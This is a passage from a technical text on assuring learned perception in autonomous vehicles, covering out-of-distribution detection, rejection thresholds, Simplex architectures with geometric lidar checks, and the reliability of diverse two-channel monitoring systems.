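Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, or *out-of-distribution detectors*, examine the picture itself. Many compare the network's internal values for a new picture with those it produced for the training pictures, and reject the new one if it is too far from all of them. A simpler detector uses the network's confidence. A classifier typically turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the detector rejects the picture if the highest probability is below a threshold. This can fail badly because the probabilities add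 up to one even when none of the options is right, so a network trained only to distinguish red signals from green ones may assign a 99% probability to "red" when shown a cow.

Such a detector can make two kinds of error. A *missed detection* occurs when it accepts an input it should have refused. A *false rejection* occurs when it refuses an input the component would have handled correctly, which leads to a spurious intervention. Judging the detector requires the rates of both errors, since a detector that refuses every input has no missed detections.

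Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested detectors on a network trained to classify small photographs of ten kinds of object, using pictures from a different collection as the unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to refuse 5% of the familiar pictures, a detector based on the network's confidence alone missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, while their improved detector missed 4.3%. However, they tuned the improved detector on examples from the same unfamiliar collection, which is impossible for inputs nobody has foreseen. Their benchmark also counts accepting a familiar picture as correct even when the network would misclassify it.

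The practical effect of these rates depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a million pictures contain 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and the improved detector would let 43 of them through. It would also refuse 49,950 familiar pictures, so about 98% of its refusals would be unnecessary. A system that stopped the vehicle at every refusal would be unusable, so the conventional function must be able to do some useful work by itself. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as part of the runtime monitoring for a camera system that looks for other aircraft.

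### Letting the classifier decline to answer

A familiar picture can still be hard to classify, for instance when glare makes two signals look alike. A *classifier with rejection* declines to answer in such cases and passes the input to the conventional channel. Suppose engineers test a classifier on 10,000 pictures and it gets 251 wrong. The 500 pictures with confidence below 0.7 include 150 of the errors. The next 1,000, with confidence up to 0.9, include 70. The next 2,500, up to 0.99, include 25, and the remaining 6,000 include 6. The engineers can now choose a threshold:

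| Threshold | Sent to conventional channel | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 251 | 2.51% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 101 | 1.06% | 350 |
| 0.9 | 1,500 | 31 | 0.36% | 1,280 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 6 | 0.10% | 3,755 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier fails to reject 12% of its errors (31 of 251) and rejects 13% of its correct answers (1,280 of 9,749). Removing each additional error requires rejecting more and more pictures. The first 500 rejections remove 150 errors, or one for every 3.3 pictures sent to the conventional channel. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 removes only one error for every 100 additional pictures rejected.

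The highest threshold isn't necessarily the safest, because the conventional channel makes mistakes too. If it gets 2% of the pictures it receives wrong, the whole system makes 111 errors at a threshold of 0.7, 61 at 0.9 and 86 at 0.99. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the general rule that an input should be rejected when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting it. Between 0.9 and 0.99 the classifier is wrong on only 1% of pictures, compared with 2% for the conventional channel, so here it should keep them. This changes if the conventional channel's mistakes are mostly unnecessary stops while the classifier's cause collisions.

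Real networks show the same trade-off. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be among the network's five best guesses for at least 98% of the photographs it answered, but it then answered only about 60% of the photographs. A conventional channel would have had to handle the other 40%, which were presumably harder. In a vehicle, rejected inputs would also tend to come together. A bank of fog may cause continuous rejections for twenty minutes, so engineers can learn little from an average workload of 15% about what the conventional channel must handle.

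### What one can claim for a learned detector

Most of these detectors are themselves learned, or depend on a learned network's internal values, so they are as hard to verify as other learned components and can be wrong in surprising ways. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of things like animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture was. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they had learned from. A detector that relied on this estimate would have accepted the house numbers more readily than the familiar pictures. The detector may also fail on the same pictures as the component it guards, which would make the whole system less reliable than if the two failed independently.

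The safest approach is to make a safety argument that does not rely on the detector. If the learned component acts only on inputs that both a conventional monitor and the learned detector accept, the detector is a caution-only component like those described earlier. Engineers can add it without assuring it to a high level, provided that the conventional function can safely take over at any moment and for any length of time. They must also show that the system would be safe without the detector.

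Developers who want credit for the errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs prevents need to measure how often it misses such inputs. By the 3/n rule, a detector that catches all of 3,000 unfamiliar test pictures misses fewer than one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Suppose the component meets a dangerous unfamiliar situation once in 100 hours. At that bound, one such situation would go undetected every 100,000 hours, which is still 10,000 times the rate that aviation permits for catastrophic failures. This calculation also assumes that the test pictures are representative of the unfamiliar situations the component will meet in use, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

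For familiar inputs, *conformal prediction* supports a better-founded statistical claim. Pagetti's group used it for the railway signals. In a simple version, engineers take 999 labelled pictures that were not used in training and score how poorly the true signal in each fits the network's output. They sort the scores from best fit to worst and use the 990th as a limit. For a new picture, the system lists every signal whose score is no worse than the limit. This list contains the true signal with a probability of at least 99%. The component answers if the list contains exactly one signal and otherwise declines.

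This guarantee needs no assumption about how the network works, but it requires the new pictures to come from the same source as the 999. It is also an average over all pictures, so if only half of the lists contain a single signal, up to 2% of the answers the component gives could be wrong. Pagetti describes a guarantee for each individual picture as the ideal, but notes that it would require knowing the distribution of the inputs.

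## Checking learned perception, and passing information between channels

A conventional channel can check every command correctly and still approve one that leads to a collision if it gets its information about the road from the same network as the planner. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and a trailer stands across the road 40 m ahead. The network misses the trailer and lists no obstacle closer than 150 m. With brakes that deliver 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop, so an acceptance check that compares 33.3 with 150 approves the command to drive on, and keeps approving it until the car hits the trailer.

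Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes of partly or fully automated vehicles for which investigators had published reports. In three, the automation did not detect what the car hit: a lorry, a semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a barrier that absorbs impacts). The fourth was the Tempe accident. The reviewers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes. Still, an action check could have helped in the first three cases only if it had its own way of detecting the obstacle.

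The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) describes such a check, which uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether the main system's planned path is safe. The Next Web (2026) counts it among the unusual parts of the company's safety case. But according to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the check's perception combines geometric algorithms with deep learning, so it is not a purely conventional channel.

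### How a geometric detector can guarantee detection

Perception Simplex, the design with two obstacle detectors described at the start, uses no machine learning in its second detector. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first reduces the task to what a car needs to avoid a collision, which is the distance to the nearest point of each obstacle and the line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting that obstacle. Overestimating the distance is dangerous, so that error must have a limit, but underestimating it only makes the car overcautious. An obstacle's height matters only for deciding whether the car fits underneath. The detector can ignore an obstacle completely hidden behind another, because a car that avoids the nearer one avoids both.

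The detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar sends out a vertical fan of beams and measures where each one lands. The line between two neighbouring points is horizontal (0°) on a flat road and vertical (90°) on the back of a lorry. The algorithm works up the fan from the road and marks an obstacle wherever this angle changes by more than 10°.

The proof is short for an upright obstacle on a flat road, where two neighbouring beams hit the obstacle and the beam below them hits the road. The angle changes from 0° to some value α, then from α to 90°. These two changes total 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues extended the analysis to sloping surfaces, obstacles with a gap underneath, inclined roads and small errors in the measured distances.

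An obstacle standing on the road is certain to catch two beams if it is at least twice as tall as the gap between them. Beams separated by 0.3° are 26 cm apart at a distance of 50 m and 52 cm apart at 100 m, so to guarantee this the obstacle must be 52 cm tall at 50 m and 1.05 m tall at 100 m. The required height grows in proportion to the distance, which is why the earlier guarantee has the straight-line form y ≥ kx + b (with k in place of the earlier a). The exact limit is jagged and often lower, because one beam can be enough, so the researchers drew a straight line above it.

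This guarantee has conditions. The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which for the lidar on Waymo's test cars means about 17 cm at 75 m. At least one beam must land on the road in front of the obstacle, which on those cars excludes everything closer than 6.7 m unless other sensors cover that area. The beams must also return to the sensor. As a rule of thumb, haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a lidar with a range of 100 m would reach 1 m in dense fog. On the simulated car that Bansal and colleagues used, the lowest beam lands 3.9 m ahead, so with a 1 m range the detector would not register even the road.

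A less obvious gap is that the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The program then groups points into objects and filters out noise to reduce false alarms, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover these steps. If the filter discarded a real obstacle as noise, the car could hit it even though the first step had correctly detected it.

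The researchers tested the whole detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings, which contain 98,224 labelled obstacles. Of these, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the method to apply. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and counted none as misses, attributing 153 to labels that did not fit the real obstacle and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into several boxes. If the 7,565 trials were independent, the 3/n rule would bound the miss rate at 0.04%, but the same vehicles appear in many successive frames, so the real bound is weaker.

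### The speed limit and the full stop

The guaranteed detection range sets the top speed, as in the earlier example with invented figures. In general, if the conventional channel takes L seconds to react and the car then brakes at a rate a, stopping from speed v takes a distance of vL + v²/2a. Setting this equal to the available distance D and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

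For the simulated car, with a = 7.5 m/s², L = 0.01 s and obstacles at least 75 cm tall, the speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. These values imply that D is only about 21 m, although the lidar has a range of 100 m. The detector will often register the obstacle much earlier, but the proof can't depend on that. The value of L is optimistic, because the researchers measured times of up to 38 ms for detection and 10 ms for a decision. Adding these gives L = 0.048 s, which lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s.

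The conventional channel stops the car only for an obstacle that the networks missed and the car could hit. To assess the risk, it takes into account every position the obstacle could reach before the car can stop.

Bansal and colleagues prove that a car below the speed limit avoids every stationary obstacle of the required height that the networks miss. They ran 2,400 simulations with initial speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and a vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead. In a third of the runs, they hid the vehicle from the networks' output. In another third, the car braked immediately, which is the best any braking system could do. Below the speed limit, the two sets had the same outcomes. Some collisions were unavoidable, since a car can't stop within 10 m from 15 m/s. Above the limit, the runs with the hidden vehicle ended in more collisions than the runs with immediate braking.

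The guarantee does not cover obstacles that the networks have detected. If a deer jumps into the road and the networks detect it, the conventional channel releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting the deer may be better than colliding with other traffic, and a channel that can only brake cannot compare the two risks. But by the same rule, Perception Simplex does not intervene if the networks detect a parked lorry and the planner steers the car into it anyway. Engineers therefore need a separate check on the planner's actions.

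*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to an air taxi, which stops and hovers when the lidar detects an obstacle that the networks have missed. The conventional channel now sets its speed limit using the flight controller's running estimate of the available deceleration, instead of always assuming the worst case. The limit grows roughly with the square root of that deceleration, so an aircraft that can currently decelerate at twice the worst-case rate may descend about 40% faster. A car could likewise set different limits for wet and dry roads, provided its estimate is reliable. In the air taxi, this information passes only between conventional parts.

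### Sending constraints back to the learned layer

Synergistic Simplex, published in 2026, also passes information between the learned and conventional parts in both directions. In one direction, when the conventional channel rejects an action, it sends the learned planner the reason so that the planner can try once more. In Bansal and colleagues' algorithm, the conventional channel translates the violated constraints into a form the planner can use, such as the location of an obstacle. If the new action also fails verification, the conventional channel carries out its own safe action.

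The first theorem is that the resulting action always satisfies the constraints. It assumes that the verification is sound, that the conventional channel has a safe action available, and that this channel's software is working within its stated conditions. The proof covers the three possible results: the system carries out either of the two learned actions only after it passes verification, and the fallback is safe by assumption. The planner doesn't have to obey the constraints, or even receive them correctly, because its second proposal goes through the same verification as its first.

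The theorem covers a single decision. For a whole journey to be safe, each action must also keep the car in the safe set. Bansal and colleagues assume this for the conventional channel's own action but not for the learned ones, so engineers have to write this requirement into the constraints. A rule that only forbade hitting something within the next tenth of a second would let the car continue at full speed until it was too late to stop.

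The algorithm also has no time limit for the second attempt. If the planner takes 0.2 seconds, a car at 17.7 m/s travels 3.5 m in that time. Engineers must either count this time as part of L or have the car start braking while the planner runs.

### Which learned outputs the conventional channel may use

Passing information from the learned channel to the conventional one is more controversial. Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may stop for a car parked in the next lane. A learned lane detector could prevent that stop, but Bansal and colleagues note that certification standards prohibit the conventional channel from using unverifiable learned information. They propose an exception based on how faults spread.

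They draw the driving software as a diagram, with an arrow from one function to another wherever the second depends on the first. A fault can travel along each arrow with some probability. They then sort the learned functions by their position relative to the learned obstacle detector, which is the part the conventional channel guards:

| Position | Example | May the conventional channel rely on it? |
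|---|---|---|
| Upstream: arrows lead from it to the obstacle detector | A network that prepares the sensor data | No |
| Independent: no path of arrows in either direction | A lane detector | Yes |
| Downstream: arrows lead to it from the obstacle detector | The planner | Excluded for now |

The upstream rule exists because one fault could disable both detectors. If the network that prepares the data deletes a pedestrian, the learned detector misses her, and a conventional detector that uses the same data may miss her too. If the fault has a 0.2 probability of disabling the conventional detector, and a missed obstacle has a 0.5 probability of making the planner fail, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, whereas Perception Simplex guarantees zero. Bansal and colleagues prove that upstream use breaks the guarantee whenever both probabilities are above zero. Using a downstream output would create a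 loop, which their model does not cover, so they leave that case to future work. The conventional channel may still read the planned path to check it.

They prove that the original guarantee still holds when the functions are independent. If the lane information is correct and only the learned obstacle detector fails, the conventional channel receives no false information and stops the fault from reaching the planner. They use the lane information to divide the road into three zones. If the detector misses an obstacle in the car's own lane, the conventional channel brakes as before. If the missed obstacle is in an adjacent lane, the channel only releases the accelerator. It ignores obstacles further away.

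The guarantee does not cover a simultaneous failure of both learned functions, but Bansal and colleagues compare the risks in that case too. Let f₁ be the probability that wrong lanes make the planner fail, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so, and f₃ the probability that wrong lanes make the conventional channel fail. When both the lanes and the obstacle detection are wrong, the probabilities of failure are

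- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no protection,
- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

With invented values of f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.2, the designs compare as follows:

| What is wrong | No protection | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Obstacle detection only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

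In the last case, Synergistic Simplex is no worse than no protection and no better than Perception Simplex, whatever the values. The added risk nearly doubles the probability of failure here, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. If f₁ were 0.01, the probability would rise from 0.01 to about 0.11. Whether the added risk matters depends on how often both functions fail together.

### Results in two simulators

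The main experiments ran in the CARLA driving simulator, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. The learned layer was TransFuser++, a driving network from *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023). To imitate a missed obstacle, Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each configuration ten times.

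When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected car collided in every run and neither protected version collided in any. No car finished the route, because the experimenters ended each run at a full stop. Ten runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 26%, so the case for safety still depends on the proofs.

The designs differed when the obstacle stood in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's own:

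| Design | Collisions | Share of runs completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 1.0 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0.1 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0.7 | 15.14 s |

Lane information clearly helped. The car completed seven of ten runs with Synergistic Simplex and one of ten with Perception Simplex. If the two protected designs had the same true completion rate, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. We can learn little from comparing their times, since only one run with Perception Simplex reached the end. The car still stopped in three runs with Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to lane estimates that placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane.

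The simulated lidar delivered only two measurements a second. With the figures from the earlier simulations, adding half a second to L would cut the speed limit from 17.7 to 14.4 m/s, so slow sensors can reduce performance more than a cautious braking rule does.

TransFuser++ can't accept outside constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car entered the zone where the conventional channel would brake. They report no completion rate for Perception Simplex in nuPlan, so it is hard to tell how much the returned constraints contributed and how much the planner did. No experiment combined the two directions of communication.

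### Two outputs of the same network

The exception for independent functions uses a narrow definition of independence. Lane and obstacle detection count as independent because neither uses the other's output, even though in TransFuser++ one network produces both from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun can spoil an image without any sensor malfunctioning, and the shared part of the network may then pass poor information to both outputs.

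This arrangement is common. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024) describes networks that detect lanes, objects and drivable road from one shared set of features, which saves a lot of computation. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes the preference for compact shared designs to tight limits on time and computing power.

Sharing does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when the lanes are correct, but it makes the lanes more likely to be wrong when an obstacle is missed. Suppose the lanes are wrong in one frame in 1,000, independently of missed obstacles. With the values used earlier, a missed obstacle then leads to failure with a probability of 0.0001 in Perception Simplex and 0.00019 in Synergistic Simplex. If the shared part of the network instead causes the miss and also corrupts the lanes half the time,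 the probabilities rise to 0.05 and 0.095. The added risk of using the lanes therefore grows from 0.00009 to 0.045.

The shared part also feeds the obstacle detector. Bansal and colleagues prohibit the conventional channel from using such a function directly, because one fault could then disable both detectors. If the conventional channel uses the lane output, a fault in the shared part could still reach it indirectly, through the lanes. A stricter rule would require that the lane output and the obstacle detector's output share no upstream learned function, and the lanes from TransFuser++ would fail it.

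Separate networks would satisfy the stricter rule but require more computing. *Real-time Joint Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation Network for Automated Driving* (2019) describes algorithms in non-shared networks as completely independent, in the sense that engineers can design and tune them separately. The networks' errors may still coincide. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) warns against assuming that perception networks are independent, even when they use different sources of data.

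### When the lanes are wrong

Bansal and colleagues reply that the Perception Simplex guarantee already excluded lane-detection errors, since it covers only faults in obstacle detection. A car that misjudges its lane may drift into oncoming traffic whichever design it uses. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which every Simplex design assumes will work.

Bansal and colleagues are right about the formal guarantee. But a conventional channel can be useful beyond what its designers have proved, and in their own comparison Perception Simplex gives more protection when both functions fail. The analogy with brakes is also weak, because engineers can establish the reliability of brakes by conventional methods, while the lane detector is learned. The experiments provide no evidence of the lane detector's reliability, since Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lanes in every scenario and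 did not measure f₃.

They also claim that wrong lanes add no new way to fail, because the car needs correct lanes anyway. That may not hold for the network they used. According to Jaeger and colleagues, TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, maps the road and lane markings as an auxiliary task, while another part of the network plans the path. They show a case where the map was quite accurate but the planned path led into the opposite lane. Presumably, a car could also stay in its lane while its map of the lanes is wrong. If it then missed an obstacle ahead, Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex might place the obstacle in the next lane and only release the accelerator. In the formulas, this is the case f₁ = 0, and the probability of failure rises from 0 to 0.1.

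The designs also assume that all sensors work and all obstacles are stationary. Bansal and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds for obstacles moving away, which makes it useful on motorways with separated carriageways. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb or a car that cuts in. The three zones could also do most harm in these cases, because an object in the adjacent lane is dangerous mainly when it may move.

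Engineers could limit the damage by using the detected lanes to relax the braking rule only outside the strip of road the car is about to cover. The conventional channel can calculate this strip from the speed and steering angle. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side, so the strip could include a margin of half a metre on each side without reaching the next lane. On a straight road, incorrectly detected lanes could then never prevent the car from braking for a stationary obstacle directly ahead. Before a bend, the calculated strip does not yet follow the road, so the car would still depend on the lane detector.

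## How reliable the two channels are together

Suppose a learned detector misses 1 in 1,000 of the obstacles for which a car must brake, and a conventional detector misses 1 in 10,000. The car brakes if either one detects the obstacle, so it fails to brake only when both miss. The two rates can be multiplied only if the detectors fail independently, which would mean that the learned detector misses just 0.1% of the obstacles that the conventional one misses. The pair would then miss 1 obstacle in 10 million. If the learned detector instead misses 5% of the obstacles that the conventional one misses, the pair misses 0.05 × 1/10,000, or 5 in a million. That is fifty times as many as under independence, but still one-twentieth as many as the conventional detector misses alone.

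### Why separate development is not enough

Two channels can fail together because they share something, such as a power supply, a sensor or a misunderstood requirement. The racing car in *HALO* (2025) combines a clustering algorithm, a neural network and radar, partly because radar can detect obstacles too distant to appear in the lidar data. Adding more methods that rely on lidar alone would not help the car find those obstacles.

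Removing everything the channels share does not make their failures independent, because some situations are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace this explanation to models by Eckhardt and Lee and by Littlewood and Miller. Reliability engineers call each occasion on which a safety system must act a *demand*. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a channel developed in the way A was developed fails on demand x, and define θ_B(x) likewise. If p_A and p_B are the averages over all demands, then

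P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. For example, suppose 1% of demands occur in fog, where the learned detector misses 10% of obstacles and the conventional one misses 1%, and neither misses anything in clear air. Their average miss rates are again 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Even if they fail independently within the fog, the chance that both miss an obstacle there is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, which makes 1 in 100,000 over all demands. That is a hundred times the product of the average rates. With these miss rates, it would be just as high even if the two development teams had worked entirely separately.

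The covariance can also be negative. If the learned detector failed only in low sun and the conventional one only in fog, they would almost never fail together. Basing the two channels on different physical principles can therefore help more than having different teams develop them.

Experiments with ordinary software support the pessimistic half of this theory. In Knight and Leveson's well-known experiment, programs from different teams tended to fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists causes of these shared failures found in later studies, including reading an ambiguous specification the same way and using similar design strategies. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applied Knight and Leveson's test to 48 programs written by AI coding agents, each run on a million inputs. Of these, 27 never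 failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Groups of programs failed on the same inputs, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages.

Littlewood and Rushby warn against concluding that diversity is useless. They point out that Airbus flight controls with diverse software had apparently had no critical failures despite massive use in service. But they complain that nobody can easily tell how much diversity has improved a particular system.

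### How often diverse detectors fail together

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* measured the overlap between pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or photographs. It reports the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the networks always fail together. When two channels have the same small failure probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

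The errors of two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Changing the network's design or how its initial weights were set made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlations to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. With separate data and an error rate of about 10% for letters, when one network misread a letter, the other misread it about 62% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors had been independent.

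With a correlation of 0.58, two networks that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together about 0.58 times in 1,000, so adding the second network would cut the failure rate by less than half. The 5% overlap in the opening example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.016. But the networks with the 0.58 correlation were small and had high error rates, and the rare failures of a good obstacle detector may overlap more or less than theirs.

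The researchers also tried to remove the dependence through training. Penalising shared errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to simulate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to match independent systems.

Agreement between confident networks is also weak evidence that they are right. The researchers sorted the letter images by how uncertain the two networks were. Even with separate training data, the correlation was at least 0.96 in the more confident half, compared with about 0.26 in the least confident eighth. Confident errors are presumably rare, and some may be due to wrong labels, but comparing the two outputs would seldom reveal them.

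A second channel is appealing largely because it seems to reduce testing. By the researchers' most favourable estimate, direct statistical proof that a car's perception is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. With two independent systems, 52 million would be enough, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them raises the number to 37 billion.

Testing the channels for independence takes nearly as many demands as testing the pair directly. To support a claim that the pair fails on only 1 in 10 million demands, two equal channels would each need a failure probability of about 1 in 3,200, and the correlation between their failures would have to be about as small. Even if the true correlation were zero, showing that it is small enough would take about 27 million labelled demands, compared with about 30 million to test the pair itself by the 3/n rule. A claim of near-independence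 therefore has to rest mainly on how the channels work.

A geometric detector has different weaknesses from a neural network, so the two may well have fewer misses in common than two networks would, but measurements are hard to find. The geometric detector that Bansal and colleagues tested on the Waymo recordings had no misses, which is encouraging but leaves nothing to compare with a network's misses. *VaLID* (2024) shows that lidar and camera networks each detect objects that the other type misses, but this evidence is qualitative and both types are learned.

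Studies that count what two systems find can also overstate how reliable the two are together. *INSIGHT* (2026) compared two ways of finding objects such as exit signs and fire alarms inside buildings. Of the 37,645 objects found, 41% were found by both, 38% by one alone, and 20% by the other alone. This suggests that the two differ greatly, but the count leaves out every object that neither found. If they missed objects independently, there would be about 19 such objects for every 100 counted, and more if some objects were hard for both. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) acknowledges the same limit for a method that looks for contradictions between two networks, which cannot detect an error that both make. To measure joint failures, engineers need a separate record of what was there.

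### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid needing the covariance when one channel is very simple. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and it might plausibly have no design faults.

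They call a channel *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Let A be the complex channel, with failure probability p_A on a random demand, and let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The derivation has two steps:

1. Both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect, so P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. B is either perfect or imperfect on all demands alike, in fog as well as in sunshine. Learning that A has failed on a hard demand therefore gives no information about whether B is perfect, and the probabilities multiply:

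P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The bound allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does, so it needs no estimate of the covariance.

The result is a degree of confidence in one design, so its users should not expect to observe that failure rate. In this example, there is a 99% chance that the pair never fails because of a design fault, and a 1% chance that it fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. The paper suggests thinking of p_B as the proportion of imperfect programs among all those a development process could produce. By that measure, the process that produced the 48 agent-written programs would have a p_B of at least 44%, since 21 of them failed on some input. The paper calls values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple software with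 formal proofs, but acknowledges that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state by itself, with very little shared equipment.
- "Perfect" covers the true safety requirement, so a program that correctly implements a wrong specification is imperfect.
- The assessors know p_A and p_B, or at least their doubts about one are unrelated to their doubts about the other.

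The last assumption often fails. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, assessors may start to wonder about B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assume that the pair always fails if such a fault exists. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

With C = 1 in 100,000 and the earlier values, the total is about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000 because C would not change. For much the same reason, British assessors often reject claims that a whole system's failure probability is below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

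A later method works even if assessors' doubts about the two channels are related. Assessors who are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is too, can be 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The remaining 15% of doubt is large for a safety-critical system. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the work to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose faults, if any, cause failures only extremely rarely. It also allows the doubts about the two channels to depend on each other.

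A learned component can serve as A, since engineers can estimate p_A by testing, but it isn't useful as B. Engineers have no explicit requirements against which to prove a network perfect, and practically every network that interprets images fails on some images. Its probability of imperfection is therefore close to 1, which leaves the bound at about p_A, as if A were the only channel. For B, Rushby therefore recommends a monitor that checks explicit safety rules.

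Perception complicates the role of B even for conventional software. The program may process lidar data perfectly while the data give a false picture of the road. Littlewood and Rushby note that how well a monitored property reflects the real event varies between demands, so engineers have to treat it as a matter of reliability. In effect, the bound gains another term:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B + q,

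where q is the probability that A fails and B receives a false picture on the same demand. Suppose the lidar data are misleading on 1 in 10,000 demands, and the learned component fails on half of those. Then q is 5 in 100,000, five times the product in the example. For a car, the overlap between failures remains important, but engineers can concentrate on measuring it for the sensors.

### Missed hazards and unnecessary interventions

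So far, only missed hazards have counted as failures. A monitor can also intervene unnecessarily, and any intervention may itself cause an accident. Let λ be the rate at which the learned component creates hazards, m the fraction that the monitor misses, s the rate of spurious interventions, and h the probability that an intervention causes an accident. If every missed hazard leads to an accident, the accident rate is

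R = λm + λ(1 − m)h + sh.

The terms cover missed hazards, necessary interventions that go wrong, and unnecessary interventions that go wrong. Suppose the learned component creates one hazard per 1,000 hours, and 1 in 1,000 interventions causes an accident. The table compares three invented settings of the same monitor, with accidents per million hours:

| Setting | Hazards missed | Unnecessary interventions | Accidents from missed hazards | Accidents from interventions | Total |
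|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Quiet | 10% | 1 per 10,000 hours | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Medium | 1% | 1 per 100 hours | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Sensitive | 0.1% | 1 per hour | 1 | 1,001 | 1,002 |

The quiet monitor misses too many hazards, while the sensitive one is slightly worse than no monitor. In this example, the rate of unnecessary interventions is s = 10⁻⁶/m² per hour, where m is the fraction of hazards missed, so halving m quadruples s. The best threshold misses about 1.3% of hazards and leaves about 20 accidents per million hours.

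A gentler intervention can reduce accidents. If only 1 in 100,000 interventions causes an accident, the monitor's best setting misses about 0.3% of hazards and leaves about 4 accidents per million hours. Better sensors that reduced unnecessary interventions a hundredfold at every setting would bring nearly the same improvement. Engineers who struggle with false alarms may therefore be able to make the fallback safer instead of improving the monitor, because a safer fallback lets them run the monitor at a more sensitive setting.

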